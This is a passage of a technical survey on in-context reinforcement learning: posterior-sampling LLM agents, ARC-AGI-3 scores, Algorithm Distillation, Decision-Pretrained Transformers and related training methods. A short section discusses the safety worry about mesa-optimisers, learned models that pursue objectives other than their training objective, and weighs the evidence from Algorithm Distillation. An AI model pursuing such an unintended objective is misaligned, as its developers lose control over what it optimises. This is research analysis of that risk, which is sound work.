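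Posterior sampling also worked on a customer service task with no fixed list of actions. The agent had 20 turns to solve a customer's problem by asking questions or suggesting solutions. When GPT-4o wrote the initial list of possible causes, the list sometimes lacked the right one, but the other language model agents still did not do significantly better than posterior sampling. When the researchers made sure the list included the right cause, posterior sampling did much better than the other agents, which did not have this advantage.

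### A river, a lock and a word game

RiverSwim is a standard test of exploration, structured much like the corridor of three rooms. The agent starts at the downstream end of a river, where swimming downstream always earns 0.005. Swimming upstream succeeds 35% of the time and carries the agent backwards 5% of the time. The upstream end has a reward of 1. Arumugam and Griffiths used a river with three states and episodes of six steps. The small reward adds up to at most 0.03 per episode, whereas an agent that always swims upstream reaches the upstream end in more than half of its episodes.

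The method of Monea and colleagues, tested with the full history of past episodes in the prompt, found the best policy by chance and kept to it in just over 25% of runs. In 60%, it settled on the small reward. Reflexion, in which the model writes advice to itself after each episode, also stopped trying to swim upstream after failed attempts.

Posterior sampling with GPT-4o did better than these agents, but its regret still grew at a nearly constant rate. The actor misread probabilities and often failed to recognize that the distant reward was worth pursuing, even when the sampled hypothesis was close to the truth. Replacing GPT-4o with o1-mini, a reasoning model, reduced the method's regret to about the level of the conventional algorithm.

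Adding one more state to the river, with episodes of 20 steps, made the system fail again. The sampler still gave some probability to moves that do not exist and invented rewards for them, and the actor again chose bad actions when given accurate hypotheses. The actor's errors were failures of planning, since it already had the information it needed. Conventional posterior sampling avoids them by computing the best policy for the sampled hypothesis, which ordinary code can easily do for four states.

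The lock and Wordle require less planning, because every digit or letter gets immediate feedback. The agent had eight attempts at the lock, where a random code has a 1 in 720 chance of being right. In Wordle, it had six attempts to find an English word with five different letters. Posterior sampling did best on both games, the same two on which In-Context Policy Iteration never found a reward.

Reflexion's written advice did not help much either. Early on, the advice was only to try untested digits or letters, without saying which, and it became specific only when little uncertainty remained. Randomly omitting part of the history, which Monea and colleagues had proposed as a way to explore, worsened results on the lock.

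In Wordle, a stronger model did not make up for a poor strategy. Every agent did better with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, but even the best DeepSeek-R1 agent that did not use posterior sampling was not significantly better than posterior sampling with GPT-4o.

### Training agents to look around

Reinforcement learning often trains agents to complete tasks, which gives them little reason to explore beyond what those tasks need. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured this effect in text environments for household chores, school science and crafting. They gave each model up to 100 steps to explore without a task and counted how many places, objects and possible interactions from a prepared list it discovered. A separate agent, always Qwen3-4B, then received the model's summary and attempted the actual tasks.

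| Model that explored | Share of list discovered | Change in later task success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Training on tasks made Qwen3-4B explore less, whereas training on bandits had made Gemma 2 explore more. A likely reason is that an agent has to try a new bandit's arms to solve it, while an agent trained on many similar households can often succeed by going straight to the usual places. The negative figures in the last column show that poor exploration can be worse than none, because its summary distracts the agent doing the task.

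Ye and colleagues then trained models on five task attempts for every exploration attempt, rewarding discoveries made while exploring. Qwen3-4B's average task success rose from 73.9% with ordinary task training to 77.2% with the mixed training, and to 79.5% when it could also explore before attempting the task. Exploring first had not helped the model trained only on tasks. The mixed training also reduced the share of repeated actions in failed attempts from 63.4% to 24.9%.

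This training requires someone to list in advance what is worth discovering. The free exploration phase also removes the trade-off in a bandit, where every round of gathering information reduces the reward.

Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, encouraged exploration without such a list. Before reinforcement learning, developers usually train an agent to imitate recorded actions. Zhang and colleagues also trained theirs to predict what the computer terminal displayed after an action, so it had to learn each action's consequences.

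After reinforcement learning, a model with 8 billion parameters solved 27.0% of terminal tasks at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 23.6% after the usual training. Its success rate on a single attempt was slightly lower, at 11.0% compared with 12.3%. Making the outputs of the model with the usual training more random did not raise its 16-attempt rate to the same level, so the improvement did not come from randomness alone. But the 16-attempt rate reflects variety between separate attempts, and the experiment does not show that the model gathers information more deliberately within a single attempt.

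### Games with unknown rules

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests exploration directly. It consists of 135 games on a grid of coloured squares, and the player gets no explanation of the controls, the rules or the goal. The score depends on the total number of actions, so it covers both working out the game and carrying out a plan (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

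According to *Schema* (2026), an agent scores (h/a)² on a level, up to a maximum of 1.15, where h is the number of actions a human needed and a is the number the agent needed. Later levels have more weight, with level 2 counting twice as much as level 1 and level 3 three times as much as level 1. Suppose that in a three-level game an agent matches the human on level 1, needs twice as many actions on level 2 and fails level 3. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0) / 6 = 25%.

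The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* (2026) reported that every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark came out. Scores then rose quickly. The table combines that report with The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). In the standard set-up, a model can keep only the notes it chooses to write. The other set-up also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories.

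| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Earlier reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, so the best models can now explore at least some unfamiliar environments efficiently.

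Language models also plan with what they discover. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules of a game as logical statements and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. These notes amount to a world model built from its own experience. In most earlier tests of written planning, the prompt supplied the rules.

An outer program can encourage the same approach. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a system in which GPT-5.6 Sol writes code that simulates the game and must state a prediction with every batch of actions. On the 25 public games, the model scored 13.3% alone and 85.1% within this system. In one game, it checked its code against 20 real frames halfway through a plan of 42 actions and went on to complete all six levels.

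Results on public games can exaggerate how well a hand-built program will work elsewhere. The Decoder describes an earlier test in which such a program raised Claude Opus 4.6's score to 97.1% on a game the program's designers knew, but the same model scored 0% on an unfamiliar game.

Models' performance still depends heavily on how they receive their history, as GPT-4's did in the bandit task. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI attributed much of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to lost memory. Preserving the model's reasoning between actions and condensing old context raised its score to 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

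GPT-6 Astra's score also depends on whether its earlier reasoning is preserved. In the standard set-up, raising its reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased its score from 38.6% to 62.7%. When its earlier reasoning was preserved, it scored over 98% at either setting. Some of its apparently poor exploration was therefore a failure to retain what it had already worked out.

The games provide less evidence about exploration with noisy rewards, because a player can often learn what a button does by pressing it once, and the rules are regular enough to write as code. In the five-armed bandit, one pull reveals almost nothing, so the agent has to retry arms that gave low rewards. The bandit studies above tested models from 2025 or earlier, so they do not show whether current models still abandon the best arm too soon. Ye and colleagues found that smaller models still explored poorly in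 2026.

Some of the progress on ARC-AGI-3 may also come from practice with similar games. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format became public, and The Decoder reports that the model improved much less on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

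## Transformers trained on the learning histories of other agents

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced Algorithm Distillation in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*. They ran ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms on thousands of small, similar tasks, recorded what the agents did while they learned, and trained a transformer to predict the agents' actions. The transformer then improved by trial and error on new tasks, with its weights fixed. Researchers disagree about whether it had learned a reinforcement learning algorithm or only a strategy that happens to suit these tasks.

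### Predicting the actions of a learner

First, a separate agent starts from scratch on each training task and learns by updating its weights. The researchers save its whole learning history, from early blunders to competent play. The transformer then reads a segment of one history, several episodes long, and predicts each action from everything before it. Training minimises the loss

L(θ) = −Σₙ Σₜ log P_θ(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

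where n runs over the histories and t over the steps. The current observation is oₜ, the record of earlier observations, actions and rewards is hₜ₋₁, and aₜ is the action the agent took. If the transformer gave that action a probability of 0.9, the step adds 0.11 to the loss. If it gave it 0.1, the step adds 2.3. The rewards are in the input, but the loss doesn't favour actions that earn more of them, so this is plain imitation.

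At test time, the context starts empty. The transformer chooses an action, the environment responds, and the result is added to the context, which keeps only the most recent steps.

Laskin and colleagues argue that a transformer trained to imitate a learning agent has to learn more than a fixed policy. Because the agent keeps improving, its next actions come from a slightly better policy than the one visible in the context. To predict them accurately, the transformer has to infer both the current policy and how the agent will improve on it. Laskin and colleagues call the second of these a policy improvement operator, and it would play the same role as greedy improvement in policy iteration.

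A few episodes contain very little improvement, which weakens the argument. In one experiment, each agent learned for 2,000 episodes on a task with a maximum reward of 2. If the reward rose evenly from 0 to 2, it would rise by 0.001 per episode, and a transformer that continued the policy in its context would predict the agent's actions almost as well as one that improved on it. The researchers kept only every tenth episode, which makes the change between neighbouring episodes ten times larger.

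A transformer could also get better at a task without an improvement operator. A context that contains a lucky success resembles an excerpt from later in a learning history, so the best prediction is that the agent will act like a more experienced one. The transformer then acts more competently and adds new successes to the context, which comes to resemble a still later excerpt.

### Training by reward over several episodes

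An older method, *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), used rewards to train a network to learn within its context. The network was recurrent, so it read one step at a time and carried information forward in its internal state. It played several episodes of the same task in a row, keeping its internal state between them and resetting it when the task changed. Training maximised the total reward across these episodes, so the network could learn any strategy that raised the total, including exploring in one episode to earn more reward in later ones. Algorithm Distillation never rewards the transformer, so any exploration has to come from the agents it imitates.

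RL² performed about as well as hand-designed bandit algorithms. With ten arms and 100 pulls, its average total reward was 83.5, compared with 82.4 for UCB. It fell behind on the hardest version, with 50 arms and 500 pulls, where it averaged 438.9, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index, a near-optimal method. When Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index's choices, it matched the index's performance. This was a small version of Algorithm Distillation, six years before that paper, and here imitating a good learner worked better than training by reward.

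### Bandits, dark rooms and a water maze

Laskin and colleagues chose tasks that an agent can't solve on sight, because only the rewards reveal what to do.

| Environment | What the agent has to find | Possible tasks | Source of the histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | the best of ten arms, in 100 pulls | rewards favour odd-numbered arms in 95% of training and even-numbered arms in 95% of the test | UCB |
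| Dark Room | an invisible goal in a 9 × 9 room, in episodes of 20 steps | 81 goals | A3C |
| Dark Room (Hard) | the same in a 17 × 17 room, with only one reward per episode | 289 goals | A3C |
| Key-to-Door | an invisible key and then an invisible door in a 9 × 9 room, in episodes of 50 steps | 6,561 pairs, fewer than 2,000 of them seen in training | A3C |
| Watermaze | a hidden platform in a 3D arena, from first-person images | unlimited | DQN |

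A3C and DQN are standard algorithms that train a neural network using rewards. In the dark rooms, the agent observes only its own position. In Watermaze, it can navigate by the coloured patterns on the walls.

The transformer improved in every environment. It matched RL² in the dark rooms, although RL² had trained on a billion steps of its own experience, and came within 13% of it on Watermaze. On the reversed bandits, the transformer did nearly as well as UCB, whereas RL² did well only on the kind of bandit it had trained on, probably because the rewards in training taught it to neglect even-numbered arms. The transformer copied UCB, which tries every arm regardless of its number.

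The most important baseline used the same transformer and context length, but was trained only on data from agents that had finished learning. It failed to improve in most environments. Laskin and colleagues explain that an expert never has to search for the goal, so the transformer had no examples of searching. The baseline improved slightly on Key-to-Door, where episodes start in random squares and the agent sometimes starts near the key.

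The full method also needed fewer steps than the algorithms it had learned from, but this does not show that it had found a better algorithm. The source agents began each task knowing nothing, while the transformer had already learned from thousands of tasks that the room contains a goal and that the goal does not move. The source algorithms also ran up to 100 copies of the agent in parallel, and the record of one copy shows fast learning because that copy benefited from the experience of the others.

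### Two to four episodes of context

If the transformer learns from earlier episodes, it should fail when its context is too short to hold any. Laskin and colleagues trained versions with different context lengths and first saw improvement when the context was about one episode long. Near-optimal learning required two to four episodes. (The paper's text places this test in Dark Room, but the figure caption places it in Key-to-Door.) Later work relies on this finding, and *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL* (2025) calls it crucial that training segments span several episodes.

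Longer contexts sometimes work less well. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, applied the method to a dark room with obstacles and episodes of up to 30 steps. A context of 100 steps, which holds at least three full episodes, worked better than one of 500 or 1,000.

A context of two episodes is too short to hold a complete search of Dark Room. Searching the 80 squares around the centre would take at least four episodes of 20 steps, and more in practice, because each episode starts at the centre and the agent has to cross squares it has already searched. The transformer's first success also drops out of the context within a few episodes, and the transformer keeps performing well only because newer successes have replaced it.

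This is a serious handicap in larger or more random environments, where an agent needs many observations to work out the rules. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) addresses it by repeatedly compressing old context into a memory of fixed size. The resulting agents used much shorter contexts and generally matched or beat ordinary Algorithm Distillation.

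### Going back to where the reward was

In a 2022 critique, Sam Marks argued that the transformer doesn't need a general algorithm to do well on these tasks. Within each environment, the tasks differ only in where the goal is, so one rewarded episode is enough to identify the task. An agent could succeed by wandering until it gets a reward, then returning to wherever it last got one. Marks suspected that the transformer had learned roughly this rule, along with a tendency to act as clumsily as the agent in its context.

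The objection applies fully to Dark Room. Every episode starts at the centre, so the transformer could earn rewards even by repeating every move of a successful episode, including the detours. The hard version only makes the search longer. Watermaze requires the difficult skill of recognising places from images, but the transformer can learn that during training. Once it has, the same rule solves the task.

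Key-to-Door needs a more complex rule. Repeating old moves fails because the starting square changes, and the agent has to visit two places in the right order. If it knows only where the key is, it has to fetch the key and then search for the door. This rule still covers only one family of tasks, and the roughly 4,500 unseen tasks mostly paired familiar key and door positions in new ways. If the training tasks were spread evenly, each of the 81 squares held the key in about 25 of them and the door in about 25. The key also has its own reward, so the agent never has to work out that an unrewarded action made a later reward possible.

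The reversed bandit is the hardest case for Marks's objection. In a bandit, "go back to where the reward was" would mean pulling an arm again whenever it has just paid, which is a poor strategy if the payouts are noisy. In the earlier bandit, where one arm pays 60% of the time and four pay 40%, an agent that stays after a reward and switches to another arm at random after a failure would choose the best arm 27% of the time. It would earn 0.455 per round, hardly more than the 0.44 it would get by choosing at random. A transformer that nearly matches UCB on such a bandit must be combining evidence from many pulls. The strength of this evidence against the objection depends on how noisy the payouts were, and Laskin and colleagues describe them only loosely. UCB is also a short formula over averages and counts, so learning to imitate it is much easier than learning an algorithm that works for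 tasks with many states.

Marks could also explain the expert-only baseline, so the baseline doesn't settle the question. Experts reach the goal in every episode, so their histories contain no failures, and the transformer never learns to go somewhere else when it gets no reward. It probably picks some goal and keeps walking there.

Another experiment provides a little evidence against the simplest form of the rule, which is to walk to any rewarded square. Laskin and colleagues filled the context with episodes from partly trained agents in Dark Room. The transformer improved on these agents until it was nearly optimal, and it got there faster when the agent was better. Under the simplest rule, one reward in the context should have been enough for near-optimal play at once. An improvement operator would produce a gradual rise, but so would the tendency to match the competence of the context.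 The published curves also average over many runs, so sudden jumps at different times would look like a gradual rise.

None of these tasks requires planning. An agent can walk to a known square in an empty room just by comparing its own position with the square's. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (2025) notes that earlier methods tend to copy the suboptimal behaviour of their source algorithms, and adds a world model that the transformer learns in context so that the agent can plan.

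### Histories with no learner in them

Laskin and colleagues' explanation depends on the source agents learning, so a natural test is to use agents that don't learn. In *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) took an expert that already had the goal's location and made it act at random with probability ε, which they lowered from 1 to 0 over the history. The result looks like a learning history, but the noise fades on a fixed schedule, regardless of the rewards the agent receives.

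Transformers trained on these histories also learned in context, in versions of Dark Room, Key-to-Door and Watermaze. They cannot have copied an update rule, because the data contained none. For this kind of data, it is possible to write down the predictions that minimise the loss:

P(a | context) = Σ P(g, ε | context) · [(1 − ε) π_g(a | s) + ε / |A|]

The sum runs over possible goals g and noise levels ε, π_g is the expert's policy for goal g, and |A| is the number of actions. The ideal predictor infers where the goal is and how noisy the expert currently is, then acts on both estimates. Its behaviour improves as rewards reveal the goal. This is very close to Marks's rule plus a tendency to match the competence shown in the context. It is also a legitimate way to learn from rewards, but only for tasks from the family the transformer was trained on. Decision-Pretrained Transformers, the subject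 of the next section, use this kind of inference more directly.

Zisman and colleagues also stopped lowering ε before it reached 0, so that even the best policy in the data was poor. The transformers did much better than that policy.

| Environment | Average reward of the best policy in the data | Average reward of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | 6.36 | 14.08 |
| Key-to-Door | 1.00 | 1.74 |
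| Watermaze | 0.52 | 0.92 |

This result has a simpler explanation than an improvement operator. Random errors go in every direction, while the expert's intended moves all lead to the goal. With five actions and ε = 0.5, the expert's preferred action still has a probability of 0.6, and each of the others has 0.1, so a transformer that favours the most probable action removes much of the noise. However, it can't make up for behaviour missing from the data. When the best policy in Key-to-Door averaged only 0.6, the transformer improved on it but rarely found the door, and at 0.3 it failed to learn.

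The speed of the fake learning also mattered. Zisman and colleagues got the best results when ε took 2,000 episodes to fall. When it took 200, the histories contained too little exploration, and when it took 4,000 or 10,000, the improvement was probably too slow to show up in a short context.

Fading noise seems to be an incomplete substitute for real learning histories. Moeini and colleagues compared the two in a single environment, the room with obstacles, where each collision has a cost. They found that a transformer trained on real histories adapted to new layouts and one trained on noisy expert histories did not, and they suggest that noise produces random variation rather than structured exploration. An expert that knows the layout also has no need to react to a collision, so its histories give no examples of learning from one.

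A general learning algorithm may not be what the noisy histories lacked, though. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) replaced the learner with a scripted teacher that sees only what the transformer will see. In the dark room, the teacher tries new moves until it finds a reward, never repeats a move that had a cost, and then takes the shortest safe path it knows back to the goal. This script nearly matches Marks's rule. Transformers trained on the teacher's histories earned more reward and incurred less cost over successive episodes on goals they had not seen.

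In a task where a simulated car has to find a goal, such a transformer succeeded 49% of the time by the end, while an earlier one trained on the histories of a real algorithm succeeded about 5% of the time. The comparison is loose because the earlier transformer was trained on only 8 tasks instead of 128 and tested on different ones. Still, a search-and-return script can produce a rising reward curve on unseen goals, so the curves in the original experiments are weak evidence for anything more general.

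### Transfer to a different kind of task

Testing an agent on unseen goals is only a mild test of generalization. Moeini and colleagues point out that if the training goals lay on the black squares of a chessboard and the test goals on the white ones, an agent could succeed by interpolating between known paths. They therefore put most training goals near the centre of the room and most test goals near the edge. Kwon and colleagues did the same, but their training goals still covered 103 of the 169 squares. In both studies, the agent's task remained to find a place and return to it.

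A decisive test would change only the task. For example, researchers could train a transformer only on Dark Room histories and test it on Key-to-Door, keeping the room, actions, episode length and starting squares the same. A3C can learn both tasks. An agent that only returns to rewarded places would find the key, then go back to it in every episode and stay there, collecting one of the two available rewards. A general learner would find that staying there earns nothing more and keep searching. Nobody appears to have published this test. Laskin and colleagues trained and tested their transformers within one environment at a time.

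Another possible test would be to move the goal partway through. Run and Ding warn that histories from unchanging tasks may teach a transformer to keep relying on whatever used to earn high rewards. The test would have to be quick, because after a few failed episodes the old success drops out of the context, and then even an agent with the simple rule starts searching again.

If a distilled transformer failed these tests, the failure would show that training on one family of tasks produces a narrow skill, but not that the method can't produce a broad one. More varied training could make the shortcut useless. Duan and colleagues trained RL² on randomly generated tasks with ten states and five actions, where each action led to random states. Knowing which state has a high reward is of little use until the agent learns how to reach it. After 100 episodes on a new task, RL² had earned a reward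 of 1,914, compared with 1,974 for an optimistic form of posterior sampling. This is better evidence of general learning than any of the dark-room results, although the test tasks came from the same random generator as the training tasks. *ICR-RL* (2025) describes OmniRL, a transformer that extends the idea to a vast number of generated tasks but works only with discrete states and actions.

The closest thing to a test of transfer between kinds of task trained language models with rewards instead of distillation. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, trained Qwen3 models on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. As in RL², a model played three episodes of the same task in a row, and its reward was the number of episodes it won. The researchers then tested the models on two games left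 out of training, navigating an unknown maze and the code-breaking game Mastermind. The 14-billion-parameter model improved greatly and matched GPT-5.2.

A rule about returning to rewarded places can't explain this, since none of the training games is about finding a place. The model must have learned something that carries over, such as using early attempts to gather information. But Mastermind resembles Wordle, where the player also deduces a hidden sequence from feedback on each guess, and a pretrained language model was trained on text about mazes and Mastermind. The experiment is good evidence that training can improve in-context learning across different games, but it doesn't show whether a transformer trained from scratch only to imitate learning histories acquires a general algorithm.

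### The dispute over learned optimisers

Algorithm Distillation attracted attention in AI safety because of an older worry about mesa-optimisers, which are trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective. That objective could differ from the one the developers trained the model on, and the model could pursue it competently in situations they had not foreseen. There were few convincing examples when Laskin and colleagues published their results. Their transformer had been trained only to predict actions, yet it appeared to run a process that increased reward with no change to its weights, so some readers took it as a mesa-optimiser found in practice.

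Marks's objection matters here because a model that only follows a fixed rule for revisiting a place is a weak optimiser. It can't optimise for reward in situations the rule doesn't cover. Marks would have counted success on a substantially different task as strong evidence for the more alarming reading, for example if a model trained only on Dark Room could collect keys and unlock boxes.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as an algorithm. Laskin and colleagues define an algorithm as any policy that depends on a long history, which includes the rule of returning to the reward. They also make the stronger claim that the transformer distilled a policy improvement operator, which would make it an optimiser, but the experiments in the dark rooms and Watermaze don't establish this.

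Even if the claim were true, it would reveal little about whether optimisers arise unintentionally, because the researchers deliberately trained the network to continue records of agents getting better at tasks. The result does make it more plausible that a transformer can contain a learning process.

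## Transformers trained to predict the best action

Algorithm Distillation trains a transformer to predict a learner's next action. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie et al., 2023) introduced the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which is instead trained to predict the actions of an expert that already knows the task and therefore never explores. DPT nevertheless explores, despite being trained to imitate this expert.

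### Learning from an expert's answers

To make a training example, Lee and colleagues choose a task at random and record some interactions with it, often from random actions. They then choose a state and ask the expert for the best action there. The transformer reads the record and the state and predicts the expert's answer. Training minimises

L(θ) = −Σⱼ log P_θ(a* | s, Dⱼ)

where a* is the expert's action in state s and Dⱼ is the first j steps of the record. The model therefore practises answering with any amount of evidence, including none.

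After training, the expert is no longer available. As in Algorithm Distillation, the model starts with an empty context and builds it up by acting, sampling each action from its predicted probabilities. If the model is given a fixed record instead, it takes the action with the highest predicted probability.

### Why imitating an expert leads to exploration

Many different tasks could have produced the same context D, and the expert may act differently in each of them. Among all training examples with this context and state s, the expert takes action a with frequency

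P(a | s, D) = Σ P(τ | D) π*_τ(a | s)

where the sum runs over tasks τ, and π*_τ is the expert's policy for task τ. If the expert's actions have frequencies q(a) and the model predicts p(a), the average loss is −Σ q(a) log p(a), which is smallest when p equals q. The ideal predictor therefore outputs the average of the expert's actions over all tasks still possible, weighted by their probability.

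Sampling from this average is posterior sampling, because an agent that draws a task with probability P(τ | D) and then acts as the expert would in that task chooses action a with the same probability. Arumugam and Griffiths needed three language model calls for this procedure, but here one forward pass gives the action probabilities.

The weights follow from Bayes' rule:

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) Π P(r, s′ | s, a, τ)

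The product runs over the steps in the context and includes the outcomes of the actions but not the reasons for choosing them. This omission is correct only if whoever chose the actions did not know the task, because otherwise the choices would reveal information about it. Lee and colleagues call records that meet this condition "compliant".

*Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (Poddar, Bao et al., 2026) illustrates the process with three doors, A, B and C, one of which has a reward behind it. With an empty context, the expert's answer is A, B or C equally often, so the model picks at random. If it tries A and finds nothing, only tasks with the reward behind B or C could have produced that context, so it gives B and C a probability of ½ each. If B fails too, every matching example has C as its answer, so the model picks C.

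The same calculation works when failures are less conclusive. Suppose the right door pays only three times out of four.

| Context | A / B / C, right door always pays | A / B / C, right door pays ¾ of the time |
|---|---|---|
| empty | ⅓ / ⅓ / ⅓ | ⅓ / ⅓ / ⅓ |
| A failed | 0 / ½ / ½ | 1/9 / 4/9 / 4/9 |
| A and B failed | 0 / 0 / 1 | 1/6 / 1/6 / 2/3 |

In the noisy version, the model sometimes returns to a door that has failed, as a good bandit algorithm should.

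The exploration depends on sampling. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making* that a model trained with squared error on continuous actions outputs the average action instead of sampling one. If the best action is equally likely to be −1 or +1, the average is 0, and trying 0 may reveal nothing about which is right. They proved that in some pricing and bandit problems, a model that predicts this average perfectly never stops losing reward. Their trained transformers did not get stuck, possibly because small prediction errors made them explore.

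### Committing to one guess

In tasks with several steps, posterior sampling uses one hypothesis for the whole episode, but a model that samples each action separately draws a new hypothesis at every step.

In Lee and colleagues' version of Dark Room, the agent starts in a corner of a 10 × 10 grid, and the expert moves first to the goal's row and then along it. If the context is empty and every square is equally likely to be the goal, an ideal predictor in row y, counting from 0, moves up with probability (9 − y)/10 and down with probability y/10. It keeps drifting back to the middle rows, and in the long run would spend only one step in 512 in the top row.

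Lee and colleagues proved that DPT matches posterior sampling exactly if the model also sees the states and actions of the current episode and treats those actions as the expert's. A first move towards the top row then makes goals near the top more likely, so the model keeps moving that way. Their experiments left out the current episode's history for convenience. This makes no difference in bandits, where an episode is one step.

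### Results on bandits and navigation

On bandits with five arms and noisy rewards, DPT's regret over 500 pulls matched that of UCB and Thompson sampling.

A second bandit experiment shows that the model can outperform the algorithm that collected its training data. The average rewards of ten arms all depended on the same two hidden numbers, so pulling one arm gave information about the others. The contexts came from a form of Thompson sampling that didn't use that information. DPT did much better than this algorithm, and nearly as well as a specialised algorithm that had the relationship between the arms built in. A model trained to imitate the original algorithm could not have done this, but DPT learned from the expert's answers, which show which arms tend to be best together.

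In Dark Room, Lee and colleagues trained DPT on 80 goals and tested it on the other 20. Given a record of random moves with an average reward of 1.1, DPT earned 61.5 in an episode of 100 steps. Starting from an empty context, it found goals faster than Algorithm Distillation and ended with more reward than RL². It also beat Algorithm Distillation when both learned from the same histories and DPT's action labels came from a trained agent, so its advantage did not depend on optimal labels.

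As in the original Dark Room experiments, once the agent has found the rewarded square, it only has to return there. A variant instead fixes the goal and shuffles the controls, so the agent has to work out what each action does. After 100 random steps, DPT acted optimally under all 20 shufflings held out from training. But five actions allow only 120 shufflings, so this is still inference within a small, known family.

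Exploration of this kind is possible without an expert. *In-Context Exploration-Exploitation for Reinforcement Learning* (Dai, Tomasi and Ghiassian, 2024) trained a transformer on series of episodes, each labelled by whether it outperformed all earlier ones, then prompted it to produce an episode that would do so. The transformer learned new grid tasks in tens of episodes, while Algorithm Distillation needed hundreds.

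### Whether trained models really sample from the posterior

The derivation describes an ideal predictor, which a trained network may only approximate. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested two properties that any posterior sampler must have in a bandit.

Only the number of pulls and the total reward of each arm should matter, not the order of the pulls. A model's current probabilities should also equal the average of its later ones over the futures it considers possible. For example, if exactly one of three doors is correct, door C might start with a probability of ⅓. If the agent tries door A, it succeeds with probability ⅓, which lowers C's probability to 0, and fails with probability ⅔, which raises it to ½. The average is ⅓ × 0 + ⅔ × ½ = ⅓, the same as before.

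DPT failed every test of the first property. Testing the second property requires a model that also predicts rewards, so Chen and colleagues built two such variants. One failed every test, and the other passed only two. Some of these models still earned about as much reward as Thompson sampling, so good exploration is weak evidence of exact posterior sampling.

However, with 5,000 samples each, the tests can reject a model whose probabilities are only slightly but consistently off. The results rule out exact posterior sampling in these small networks, but not a useful approximation of it.

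### Contexts the model has never seen

DPT's main weakness is that its training contexts must resemble the ones it is given in use. Training contexts come from random actions or another algorithm, while the contexts in use come from the model's own actions. In a bandit, random pulls cover most situations. But if an agent must walk many steps to reach any door, random walks rarely reach one, so most training contexts contain no information about the reward. The number of possible histories also grows exponentially with their length.

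In *Transformers as Decision Makers*, Lin, Bai and Mei (2023) proved a bound on the error of such models. The bound grows with the mismatch between the expert and the algorithm that collected the contexts. Wang and colleagues note that this mismatch can grow exponentially with the number of rounds, which makes the bound too loose to guarantee anything. To address this, they had the partly trained model generate two thirds of the histories used later in training. They applied this method to bandits, pricing and inventory management, where actions do not change the state.

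Poddar and colleagues extended the idea to navigation and robotics with a method called ASTEROID. It starts by training a student on expert demonstrations without any context, then repeats three steps:

- The student plays several episodes of a task without knowing what is hidden.
- The expert, which does know, plays one episode of the same task.
- The student learns to predict the expert's actions, with its own earlier episodes as context.

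The number of student episodes rises by one each round. With three doors, the first student guesses at random, the second learns to switch doors after one failure, and the third learns what to do after two. When a task lasts only one episode, the expert takes over from the student partway through.

The expert acts out a whole trajectory instead of correcting each of the student's steps. Poddar and colleagues found that DAgger, an older method that does correct each step, could do worse than plain imitation. This happens because corrections for different hidden goals pull the student in different directions at every step, the same problem that kept the Dark Room agent near the middle. In ASTEROID, the student also sees the expert's trajectory so far, so it learns to continue towards one goal.

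### Linear and quadratic error

Suppose a model differs from posterior sampling with probability ε per episode, on histories like those in its training data. If the training histories came from posterior sampling itself, the model's own history still matches them at the start of episode k unless it has already made a mistake. The chance of an earlier mistake is at most (k − 1)ε, so the total chance of error in episode k is at most kε. Over K episodes, this adds up to

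ε(1 + 2 + … + K) = εK(K + 1)/2

which grows with the square of K. Training on the student's own histories removes the mismatch and leaves a total of εK. With ε = 0.01 and 20 episodes, the bounds are 2.1 and 0.2. If each episode is worth at most 1, they also limit the reward lost relative to posterior sampling.

Both bounds are upper limits, so a model trained on fixed data may do better than its bound. The linear bound also assumes that training makes ε small on histories that keep changing as the student improves, and it applies to the best student from any round, which may not be the last. Even then, regret never levels off, because the model keeps making errors at the same rate.

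### Eleven environments and a frontier model

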